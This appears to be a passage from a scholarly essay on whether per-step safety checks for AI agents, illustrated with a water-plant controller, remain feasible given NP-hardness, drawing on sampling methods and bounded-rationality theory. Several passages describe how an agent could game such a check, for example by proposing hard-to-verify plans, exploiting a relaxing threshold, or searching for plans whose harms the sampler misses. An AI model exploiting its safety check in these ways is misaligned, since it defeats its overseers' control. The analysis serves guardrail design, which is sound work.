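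The competition rules reflect the same asymmetry. A solver can back a yes answer with a solution that anyone can check in moments, but it must back a no answer with a proof. In 2025 the organisers gave the proof checkers up to 45,000 seconds, nine times as long as the solvers had, and counted a formula as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Yet the asymmetry hardly shows in the results. Codel and colleagues report that the best sequential solvers in each category found solutions to 173 formulas and proved 161 others unsolvable. Proving that a formula has no solution seems to be about as feasible as finding one, as long as nobody designed the formula to exploit the asymmetry. The asymmetry matters mainly when someone builds a plan around it, which the parity argument was supposed to rule out.

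The parity argument fails as a general defence, but as long as the model itself is right, a check can still avoid approving dangerous plans by requiring the solver to prove that no flood is possible. A correct solver may run out of time on a hard plan, but it never gives a wrong answer about the formula. The check would reject the controller with the hidden code because it couldn't rule out a flood, even though it never found the code. Designers could also require the agent to supply a proof with each plan.

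Under this rule, the check also rejects useful plans that are hard to verify. The number of these plans depends on the plant and the agent, and designers can measure it. An agent could also abuse the rule by proposing only hard-to-verify plans, which would force the check into its fallback at every step. If the fallback is to do nothing while a tank fills up, that alone could cause the flood.

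## Approximate checks and their errors

A satisfiability solver gives an exact answer or none, but a check might need only an approximate number. Premise 1 of the objection rules this out by requiring the exact value. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on which errors the designers can accept. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 2%.

- With a small absolute error, the estimate is off by at most a fixed amount. If the amount is one percentage point, anything from 1% to 3% will do.
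- With a small relative error, the estimate is off by at most a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, anything from 1% to 4% will do.
- A safe bound is never below the true probability, so 2%, 30% and 100% all qualify.

Absolute and relative error differ little for a harm this likely. But if the true probability is 3 in a billion, an estimate within one percentage point of it could be zero, while an estimate within a factor of 2 must be between 1.5 and 6 in a billion.

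### Simulating forward from the present

The simplest method is to run the model many times and count how often harm occurs. In a Bayesian network, each run draws a random value for every variable, parents before children, using the probabilities in the tables. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to make

$$N = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

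runs. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, and the size of the model doesn't appear in it. An error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, whether the model has ten variables or ten million. A larger model makes each run longer, but only in proportion to the number of variables.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) reports a calculation by Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, that it would take more than 25,000 samples to give odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. Hoeffding's inequality lowers this to about 9,500.

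The method works even on the 699-node network built from a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, where 18,400 runs take about 13 million steps, or roughly a hundredth of a second. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the method doesn't always determine whether the formula has a solution. If the formula has a million solutions among its $10^{30}$ assignments, almost certainly none of the runs will show harm. The estimate of zero is then correct to within a percentage point, even though the formula has solutions.

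So premise 1 is false for any check where an error of this size is acceptable. If the threshold is 10%, for example, the verdict is reliable unless the true risk lies between 9% and 11%. But the method requires a fixed rule for the agent's later actions and a known starting state for each run.

### Working out the present from evidence

A motion-capture system supplied the starting positions for the simulations in Winfield's consequence engine. The water-plant agent may have only sensor readings, from which it must infer which valves are jammed. The generic check includes this inference because it requires the probability of harm given the history.

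One method starts the runs at an earlier time and discards every run that doesn't match the readings. If there are 20 readings and each matches in half the runs, about one run in a million is kept, so getting 18,400 usable runs takes about 19 billion in total. Another method, likelihood weighting, sets each sensor to its actual reading and weights the run by how probable that reading was. This keeps every run, but nearly all of them may have negligible weights. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that both methods take exponential time when the observations are rare.

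Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, whether the goal is a small absolute error or a small relative one (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Randomised methods can't do this quickly either, unless they can solve every NP problem quickly. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* states that the problem is NP-hard for any absolute error below 0.5. At 0.5 it becomes trivial, because a check that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than that.

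A small addition to the formula network shows why. Suppose the plant has 100 valves that the agent can't inspect, each jammed with probability 1/2, and a combination of jams is dangerous if it satisfies the formula. An alarm sounds if the combination is dangerous or if the alarm malfunctions, which has probability $2^{-110}$. The alarm is sounding, and the check must estimate the probability of danger.

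If the formula has no solution, the alarm must have malfunctioned, and the probability of danger is 0. If the formula has a solution, a dangerous combination has a prior probability of at least $2^{-100}$. That makes it at least 1,024 times as likely as a malfunction, so the probability of danger is at least 0.999. Even an estimate that is off by 0.49 is enough to distinguish the two cases, so it would solve 3-SAT.

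#### Keeping a running estimate

In practice an agent would update its estimate of the present with each new reading. Sanborn (2015) describes one common method, the particle filter, in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition*. The agent keeps a set of guesses about the hidden state and reweights them after each reading by how well they predicted it. In the simplest version, one guess soon has nearly all the weight. Better versions replace the worst guesses with more successful ones.

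A safety check can fail when a hazard is missing from the collection of guesses. If a cracked seal has a prior probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 initial guesses includes it is only about 10%. If none does, a filter that only reweights and copies its guesses can never add it, however strongly later readings support it.

#### Networks that are easy to approximate

The hardness proof relies on extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximation is NP-hard even with a single piece of evidence if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomised method for networks without such probabilities. According to Huggins, the method requires that a variable's parents change the probability of any of its values only by a limited factor.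 A pump that fails with probability one in a million when cool and three in a million when hot meets this condition, because the factor is only 3. The condition rules out a tank that always fills when valve 12 is open and never otherwise.

Huggins concludes that determinism is the problem. If every rule in the formula network held only 99% of the time, harm would have a probability of at least 1% whether or not the formula had a solution, and the effect of any solutions on that probability would be too small to detect. But an engineer's rules for a plant are mostly deterministic. Long records of evidence are also a problem. If each sensor reading can change a run's weight by a factor of 9, 20 readings can change it by a factor of about $10^{19}$.

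Dagum and Chavez identified another easy class of networks. For each variable, they take the largest factor by which its parents can change its probabilities, and multiply these factors together. The running time of their estimation method grows as the fourth power of the product. With 100 variables and a factor of 1.05 each, the product is about 130 and its fourth power about 300 million, which is manageable. With a factor of 2 each, the method is far too slow. Exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks whose product is barely above 1, although computing a good estimate for them is not. For such networks, proving premise 2 does little to show whether a check can work.

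These results are about probabilities, which are sums over many outcomes. The single most probable explanation of the evidence is harder to approximate. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi prove in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that approximating it stays NP-hard even without extreme probabilities. The Bayesian guardrail's search for a cautious but plausible theory is a maximisation of this kind, so simulation alone may not make it fast.

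### Relative error and rare harm

A guaranteed relative error is hard to achieve even when the agent knows the present state exactly. An estimate within a factor of 2 of the true probability of harm, or even a factor of a million, must be 0 when that probability is 0 and positive when it is positive, however small. Computing such an estimate therefore determines whether harm is possible at all, which in the formula network means solving 3-SAT.

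Approximate counting is still easier than exact counting. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a fast randomised method can estimate the number of solutions to within a small factor if it can call a satisfiability solver. The usual technique adds random constraints, such as "an even number of these 50 variables are true", each of which removes about half of the solutions. If some solutions remain after 60 constraints but usually none remain after 61, there were about $2^{60}$ to begin with. With 100 coins, that means the probability of harm is about one in a trillion. Forward simulation would need about a trillion runs to observe the harm once. However, the solver may be slow, and these constraints are difficult for clause learning.

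A check with a threshold doesn't need a relative guarantee all the way down to zero. It only needs to establish that the risk is below, say, one in a million. Forward simulation can do this for a model of any size, and the number of runs depends only on the threshold. If the true risk is one in a million or more, the chance that $N$ runs all end without harm is at most

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^N \approx e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

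This falls to 5% when $N$ is about 3 million. For 30 candidate actions, the check needs 90 million runs. Winfield's consequence engine ran 60 ten-second simulations a second, so checking a single step would take about 17 days. To finish in half a second, the simulator would have to be 3 million times as fast.

This delay comes from the rarity of the harm, not from NP-hardness. It would be the same for a model with five variables that a computer could solve exactly in a microsecond. Greater confidence adds little to the delay. Reducing the chance of wrongly passing an action from 5% to one in a million increases the runs per action from 3 million to 13.8 million.

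The test also produces false alarms near the threshold. An action with a risk of one in 2 million is acceptable, but the check will reject it 78% of the time because at least one of the 3 million runs will end in harm. Estimating the risk takes even more runs than testing it against the threshold. The formula that Dagum and Chavez use requires about 59 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million risk to within 50% at 95% confidence.

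#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers enormously. The check simulates an altered model in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration by giving each run a weight. The weight is the run's probability in the real model, $P$, divided by its probability in the altered one, $Q$:

$$P(\text{harm}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{harm}(f_i)\,\frac{P(f_i)}{Q(f_i)}$$

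Suppose the basement floods only if three particular valves all jam, each independently with a probability of 1%. The true risk is one in a million. The altered model raises each probability to 50%, so one run in eight ends in a flood, and each flood gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$. Counting runs without a flood as zero, the expected average weight is one in a million, which matches the true risk. About 700 runs give a typical error of 10%, compared with 100 million for ordinary simulation.

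The engineers could choose a good altered model because they knew what causes floods. Suppose a cracked seal also floods the basement, with a probability of two in a million, and nobody thought of it. The altered model leaves the seal as it was, so if each batch has 700 runs, only about one batch in 700 will include a crack. In nearly every other batch, the check will report a risk of about one in a million when the true risk is three in a million, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake. An agent that searches for plans that pass the check would tend to find plans whose harms the check misses in this way.

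Sanborn says importance sampling works well if the substitute distribution closely resembles the target and is inaccurate if they are very different. The ideal substitute would produce only harmful futures, in proportion to their real probabilities. But in the network built from a formula, the harmful futures are the formula's solutions, so building this substitute would require solving the formula first.

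### Searching through the agent's later actions

Forward simulation assumes a fixed rule for what the agent does next. A check that must find the best or worst thing the agent could do later has to search, and sampling can help with that too. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a method called sparse sampling, which needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state.

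From the present state, the method tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times. From each resulting state it does the same again, until it has looked $H$ steps ahead. It then works backwards. The value of an action is the average over its $C$ samples, and the value of a state is that of its best action. The total number of simulated actions is about

$$(kC)^H.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula because an average over $C$ samples is about as accurate with $10^{30}$ possible next states as with ten. For the plant with 100 valves and 200 actions, looking three steps ahead with ten samples per action takes 8 billion simulated actions, or 8 seconds at a billion a second. A table of the plant's settings would be far too large to sweep through.

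But the number of simulated actions grows exponentially with the horizon. Ten steps would take about $10^{33}$. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that no method can avoid exponential growth if it can only draw samples from a simulator. For example, each step might offer two actions, with every sequence leading to a different state and only one final state being harmful. After 40 steps there are about a trillion final states, and sampling the others doesn't reveal where the harmful one is. A check with access to the model's rules might find it faster.

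Rare harms make the search much larger, because ten samples per action will almost never include an event with a probability of one in a million. With 3 million samples per action, searching just two steps ahead would take $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ simulated actions, or more than 11 years at a billion a second.

### The dispute over approximation in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have argued about a similar problem since well before anyone proposed these checks for AI agents. Many of their models describe perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Such inference is NP-hard in general, yet people do it quickly. A common reply is that the mind only approximates Bayesian inference.

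Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this reply is not enough. Their main example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, which is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation almost as probable, or even one whose probability is at least $q$, for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1. They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but say this happens only on some inputs, where the problem was tractable anyway. They propose stating which inputs the model covers, such as networks with a small treewidth, and proving that the calculation is fast for those.

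Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, add that "approximation" can mean several things. An approximate explanation may be nearly as probable as the best one, may resemble it, or may be likely to be the best one. An explanation can be nearly as probable as the best one without resembling it, so a safety check could correctly estimate that something is wrong but identify the wrong valve as the cause.

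Kwisthout and van Rooij also show where sampling does work. In their example, the best explanation depends on unobserved facts, and the aim is to find the explanation that wins in the most possible worlds. The method samples some worlds, finds the winner in each and takes a majority vote. With two candidates, if one wins in 90% of worlds, a vote among 11 samples is wrong about three times in 10,000. If it wins in only 51%, the same reliability takes tens of thousands of samples. The method is fast if one explanation wins by a wide margin, the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values. Kwisthout and van Rooij conclude that approximation is useful but does not solve every case.

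Defenders of sampling models reply that the method has a strong record. According to Zhu and colleagues, one of the major discoveries of computational statistics is that sampling can often approximate complicated distributions efficiently where symbolic calculation is intractable. They accept that small samples produce errors, and argue that these errors explain many of the mistakes people make when they judge probabilities. Sanborn similarly argues that these algorithms make probabilistic reasoning achievable in situations that suit them, and that their failures elsewhere can explain human biases.

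The critics seem right about the mathematics, and the defenders' reply doesn't really dispute it. The defenders are explaining an imperfect mind, so an algorithm that fails where people fail counts in their favour, but mistakes in a safety check have no such value. However, engineers are in a better position than psychologists to follow the critics' advice, because they can sometimes build the agent's model with a convenient structure, while psychologists have to discover whether the brain's models have one.

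Some philosophers and cognitive scientists question whether "approximates" explains anything here. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) finds problems with three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another. van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) reject the suggestion that people merely behave as if they made the calculation, because behaving that way in every case would itself require a fast method. The same applies to the neural networks that might supply the Bayesian guardrail's estimates. Training can make a network accurate on the kinds of cases it has seen, but researchers don't expect any network of reasonable size to be accurate on every possible case.

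### Missed harm and false alarms

Suppose a check makes ten runs for an action and none ends in harm. If the check estimates risk as the share of runs that end in harm, its estimate is zero and the action passes. This check would miss a true risk of 5% about 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues propose that people avoid such extreme judgements by combining their samples with a prior. With the simplest prior, which treats every possible risk as equally likely, the estimate after ten harmless runs is 1/12, or about 8%. A check that used this estimate with a threshold of one in a million would reject every action, even harmless ones, until it had made about a million runs.

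If the model is right, a check that uses an upper bound on the probability of harm won't approve an action whose probability exceeds the threshold. *Probabilistic Inference* describes methods that return a range certain to contain the true probability and may narrow the range as they keep running. A check can stop such a method at any time and compare the upper end of the range with the threshold. A valid upper bound is always available, because no probability exceeds 1.

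Hardness limits how tight the bound can be. In the alarm example, a valid bound is at least 0.999 whenever the formula has a solution. If a fast method with valid bounds always returned less than 0.999 when there was no solution, it would solve 3-SAT. So unless P equals NP, any fast method whose bounds are always valid must sometimes return 0.999 or more when the true probability is zero.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives a valid but very loose bound on the probability of harm. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior probability by the predicted probability of harm. It then divides the highest product by $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. For 1,024 theories with equal priors and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this multiplies the product by 20,480, so an action passes a 10% threshold only if every theory's product is below about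 5 in a million. The paper favours the tighter bound in the guardrail's second version, and leaves open how to keep a guardrail from massively overestimating harm.

In the plant with 100 valves, a fast method can produce either error. Suppose the valves form 50 pairs, and the basement floods if both valves in any pair jam. Each valve has a one in 10,000 chance of jamming during the period the check covers, and the threshold is one in a million.

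A quick safe bound uses only the fact that the two valves in a pair can't jam together more often than either one jams. Each pair then adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk, and the 50 pairs add at most 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the threshold. Opening or shutting one valve affects only one pair, so the bound is nearly the same for all 200 actions, and the check rejects them all. If the valves jam independently, the true risk is about $50 \times 10^{-8}$, or one in 2 million, and all 200 rejections are false alarms.

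The designers could instead have the check assume that the valves jam independently, as the fastest variational methods would. These methods replace the model with a simpler one, and Sanborn notes that more computing time doesn't eliminate their errors. The check would then estimate the risk at one in 2 million and pass every action. But if the jams come from a frost that has a probability of one in 10,000 and jams every valve at once, any two valves jam together as often as one valve jams. The true risk of a flood is then one in 10,000, which is 100 times the threshold.

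A bound that takes slightly more computation gives the right answer for both plants. For each pair of valves, the check calculates the probability that both jam, taking frost into account, and adds up the results. The total is one in 2 million without frost, so the check passes the actions, and 0.5% with frost, so it rejects them. The bound is still safe, and it takes 50 small calculations instead of a sum over $10^{30}$ settings.

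## Bounded rationality and what it asks of a safety check

In the plant with 50 pairs of valves, the quickest safe bound rejected every action, while a slightly slower one gave the right verdicts. Either the designer in advance or the agent at each step has to decide how much calculation is worth the time. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name of bounded rationality, the study of good decisions by agents with limited time, memory and information. Under all of their theories, a good agent need not finish the full calculation, so premise 1 does not hold as a general demand. The theories differ on what the agent should do instead, and some of the approaches are much safer than others.

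### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon, who started the field, wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations economic theory attributed to them. He suggested that they look for an option that is good enough, a strategy he later called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide that \$15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it, without working out whether a better one would come. Simon called this cut-off the aspiration level.

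When an action could have several outcomes, Simon's rule has the agent first look for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

The generic check already satisfices, because it accepts any action with a risk below the threshold rather than looking for the safest one. This spares the agent from comparing all 200 actions, but it doesn't make the prediction for any single action easier. Checking that all of an action's outcomes are satisfactory amounts to asking whether harm is possible, which is NP-complete for a Bayesian network. Simon's savings in chess came instead from a player's ability to recognise some positions as clearly won without looking further. A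 check can save time in the same way by recognising some states as clearly safe, such as when the main pump is off and every tank is nearly empty.

In Simon's theory, when a person can't find a satisfactory option, their aspiration level falls until one turns up. This would be dangerous in a safety check. The check would relax its threshold whenever the agent's situation was bad or its proposals were poor, and an agent could get any action approved by proposing enough bad ones first. Simon also describes another response, in which the person keeps the same aspiration level and searches for more options. He saw this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were reluctant to choose from the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. The equivalent for a per-step check is to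 keep the threshold fixed and ask the agent for new proposals.

### When another calculation is worth its cost

Simon's rule defines when an option is good enough, but not how long to search for one. The statistician I. J. Good addressed this in 1971 with what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." An agent with type I rationality, by contrast, chooses the best action as if thinking took no time or effort.

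Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing calculations. Let $\hat u(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of the value of action $a$, and $\hat u_c(a)$ its estimate after it has done calculation $c$. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the calculation is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat u_c(a)\right] - \max_a \hat u(a) - \text{cost}(c).$$

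The first two terms give the expected improvement in the decision. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out, the full definition also allows for further calculations after $c$, and the agent should stop and act once no calculation has a positive value.

Suppose the water-plant agent expects shutting valve 7 to be worth 10 units and opening valve 12 to be worth 9, the average of two equally likely values, 5 and 13. One simulation would show which value is right. If it is 13, the agent switches to valve 12 and gains 3 units, and if it is 5, the agent keeps its first choice and gains nothing, so the expected gain is 1.5 units. If the delay loses 1 unit, the simulation has a net value of 0.5 and the agent should run it. If the delay loses 2 units, the net value is −0.5 and the agent should act at once. If the two possible values for valve 12 were instead 8.5 and 9.5, the simulation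 would be worthless even if it took no time, because neither result could change the agent's choice.

Programs usually apply the version of the rule that looks only one calculation ahead. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selecting Computations* that this version tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one calculation. This is a serious flaw in a safety check. If the agent would give up its preferred action only after two alarming simulations, each simulation looks worthless by itself, so the agent runs neither.

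Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one calculation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew the true value of every action. The actual number of calculations can be far above the average, however. In one of their examples, the first option succeeds half the time, and the second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. If each simulation of the second option costs 0.005 of a success, the best policy is to continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but about three times in 10,000, the agent is still undecided after 20. At two decisions a second, that would happen about every half hour, so an agent with a fixed time for each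 step still needs a rule for what to do when time runs out.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish several meanings of "rational". A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at the right moment. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that always chooses the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. The NP-hardness objection is a good argument against per-step checks that are only calculatively rational.

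Russell and Subramanian prefer a standard that a real machine can meet, which they call bounded optimality. They judge whole programs instead of single actions. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ the environments it may face, with their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

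where $V$ is the expected value of everything that happens when the machine runs program $l$. Slow programs do badly by this measure because the world changes while they run. Such a program always exists, as Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others.

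The designers supply the value $V$, and the agent need not contain any description of it. If the check's stopping rule used the agent's own goals instead, an agent that gave little weight to floods would spend little time checking for them.

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives, and slower neural networks read more accurately. If the time available is known exactly, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. If the arrival times are random, the machine does better by running a quick network first and then slower ones, and using the best answer it has when the next letter comes. The program starts with a rule that takes no time and sends the letter to the reject bin, so there is always an answer. With about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about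 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

A per-step check that uses upper bounds on the risk can work the same way. It starts with the verdict "reject", computes tighter and tighter bounds, and changes the verdict only if a bound falls below the threshold, so it always has an answer on time.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply a similar idea to people and call it resource rationality. Of the strategies a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one best balances good results against time and effort. Griffiths, in *Humans*, describes this as closely related to bounded optimality. Researchers have mainly used the idea to explain why people think as they do, including why they make predictable mistakes. A shortcut that saves effort on thousands of ordinary choices can be resource-rational even if it sometimes fails badly, so a designer can't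 assume that a resource-rational strategy is safe.

### The cost of deciding how to think

An obvious objection to these theories is that choosing what to calculate is a calculation too, and may itself be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), proved that it often is. (Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason.)

Their first problem is to divide a fixed amount of time among several calculations, when the agent knows exactly how much each would gain from any amount of time. In their example, a newspaper wants to improve its delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by giving all six to the third city, so one more hour changes the entire plan. The problem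 is NP-complete because a calculation may produce nothing until it has run for a while. Choosing which calculations to start is then like packing a knapsack with items of different weights and values, which is also NP-complete.

This result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the problem is easy if each calculation gains less and less from extra time. Their proof also doesn't rule out methods that are fast when the numbers are small. To divide 500 milliseconds among 30 candidate actions in whole milliseconds, a program can fill in a table of the best result for the first action alone, then for the first two, and so on. This takes at most about 7.5 million steps, or less than a hundredth of a second at a billion steps a second.

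Their second problem is to decide which actions to evaluate when the results are uncertain. It is NP-hard even if a single test settles the value of each action.

The third is PSPACE-hard, and it is the most relevant to safety. A robot finds a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but either action destroys the robot if it has misjudged the gap. Walking away is worth 0. The robot has time for two of three tests:

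- Is it inside a building? A yes means the gap is a staircase, and a no rules out nothing.
- Does a dropped object make a sound when it lands? A yes rules out a canyon, and a no rules out a staircase.
- Can it walk around the gap? A yes rules out a canyon, and a no rules out nothing.

If the true state allows both answers, each is equally likely. The best plan is to drop an object first, then run the building test if there is a sound and the walking test if there isn't. Because being destroyed counts as infinitely bad, the robot acts only if it is certain what the gap is. Even with the best plan, it walks away three times out of four, although there is a canyon only one time in three. With only three states, a computer can find this plan by trying every plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of tests.

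Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning. They suggest looking for methods that are usually fast, methods for special cases, and approximations. NP-hardness does not show how hard a particular agent's cases are, either for metareasoning or for the safety calculation itself.

#### The regress

A second objection is that if an agent weighs the resources its calculations use, it should also weigh the resources that this weighing uses, and so on with no natural place to stop. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises this against metareasoning as a model of limited agents. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that the regress can cause trouble even when deciding optimally when to plan and when to act takes only polynomial time, as it does for planning with a listed model. The decision still takes appreciably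 longer than the planning, so the agent has to divide its time between the two, which is another problem of the same type. The paper uses approximations instead.

One reply is to make the top level so simple that it takes a known, fixed amount of time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* treats this time as a constant and divides the remaining time between deciding how to solve the problem and solving it. An agent might always spend the first 5 of its 500 milliseconds choosing which bounds to compute, using a rule it never reconsiders.

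Bounded optimality provides a more complete reply. The designers choose the program, so it doesn't have to check that its rules are right before following them. If it does well in the environments it will face, it doesn't also need to calculate whether it is calculating the right amount.

#### The designers' problem

This moves the difficulty to the designers, who must find the program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for anything much richer than their mail sorter. They propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets the worst-case version if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would let it do at least as well as any other program in every sufficiently complex environment.

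This gives the designers considerable freedom. For example, if they don't know how long the check will have at each step, they can run programs built for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 milliseconds and so on, one after another, and keep the best answer so far. In the simplest case, if this sequence runs on a machine four times as fast, its answer whenever time runs out is at least as good as the one the ideal program for that deadline would give on the original machine.

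Designers can also learn a program from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the learned procedures are nearly the best of their kind, and the estimates of their quality are nearly right, the resulting program is nearly optimal. The estimates are the weak point for safety because they can miss rare disasters. If a procedure causes a disaster once in 100,000 uses, the designers would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With a few thousand trials, they might well prefer it to a slower procedure that never causes a disaster.

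### When a rare catastrophe dominates

Under all these theories, an agent should stop calculating when the expected gain from continuing doesn't justify the resources needed. This rule is sensible when errors are modest and equally likely in both directions, but a small chance of a very large loss can change whether the agent should stop.

Suppose opening valve 12 is worth 20 units, leaving it shut is worth 0, and each second of delay loses 0.1 units. The estimate of 20 could be wrong by 5 in either direction. The agent would open the valve at 15 as well as at 25, so correcting this error is worth nothing and the agent should open the valve without further thought.

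Now suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that the plant's rules contain an overlooked route by which opening the valve releases chlorine gas, with a loss of a million units. A full search of the rules would settle whether this route exists. Without the search, the expected loss from the gas is 10 units, so opening the valve still looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10 units. With the search, the agent can leave the valve shut if the route exists and open it otherwise, which raises the expected value to almost 20 units. The search is therefore worth about 10 units, and the agent should be willing to delay for up to 100 seconds to complete it.

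| Chance that the route exists | Value of opening without a search | Choice without a search | Value of the search | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 19.99 | open | 0.01 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 19 | open | 1 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | open | 10 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | −80 | leave shut | 20 | 200 seconds |

The agent's decision to search depends almost entirely on the chance in the first column, which it has no easy way to estimate. If the true chance is one in 100,000 and the internal model puts it at one in 100 million, the agent will give up after a tenth of a second and never do the search that would have corrected the mistake.

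The table also shows that an enormous possible loss would not make the agent think forever. The search is never worth more than 20 units, however bad the accident would be, because the agent can always leave the valve shut. This limit depends on having a safe default. If a tank is about to overflow and each second of delay loses 100 units, a search worth 10 units justifies only a tenth of a second of delay, and neither acting nor waiting is safe.

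Designers can avoid relying on the agent's own estimate by making the check a fixed requirement. The agent may open the valve only if the calculation has brought the risk below the threshold, whether or not it expects the calculation to pay off. A 50-second search uses up 5 of the 20 units that the action is worth, and it finds nothing in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. The requirement may look wasteful by the agent's own figures, but it protects against those figures being wrong. In Simon's terms, the designers let the agent satisfice on usefulness while holding it to a fixed level of safety.

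### A standard of safety and a method of checking it

Long before computers, critics of utilitarianism raised a similar objection. The theory judges actions by their effects on general happiness, and the critics said nobody has time to work out all those effects before acting. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that navigation is based on astronomy even though sailors have no time at sea to calculate the Nautical Almanack, the tables of the positions of the stars and planets. They take the tables with them, already calculated.

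In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales drew a general distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A theory may give the first without the second. An act utilitarian can consistently hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences and that people shouldn't try to find it by calculating consequences each time.

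In per-step checks, the exact probability of harm is the criterion and the check is the procedure. Premise 1 of the NP-hardness objection equates the two. The criterion can be useful even if no agent ever computes it in operation. For the plant with 15 valves, designers can calculate the exact answer for all 983,040 combinations of a setting and an action, run a quick check on the same cases, and count its missed harms and false alarms. For the plant with 100 valves, they can prove that a bound, such as the sum of the risks of the 50 pairs of valves, is never below the true probability, without knowing that probability.

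The distinction doesn't help every design, though. An approximation to Golden Handcuffs could agree well with the exact calculation on average and still lose the tiny probabilities that its protection depends on. A check can also match the exact answers on a small plant and fail on a large one, where nobody has exact answers to compare it with.

Russell and Subramanian suspect, without claiming a proof, that designs meant to find the exact answer eventually may be poor starting points for programs that must work within computational limits. If so, the best quick check may be nothing like a shortened version of the exact calculation, but we could still use the criterion to judge it.

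#### Bounded Morality

A recent framework combines bounded rationality with a standard of this sort. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), describe a moral decision by its breadth, which is the number of parties and relationships that the agent represents separately, and its depth, which is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simple model, breadth $b$ and depth $H$ must satisfy

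$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \leq B,$$

where $B$ is the computing budget and the other letters are constants. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $p$ are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead, while one with a breadth of 100 can look only 9. The framework measures the quality of a strategy by its regret, which is how much worse its choices turn out than those of an ideal agent without limits.

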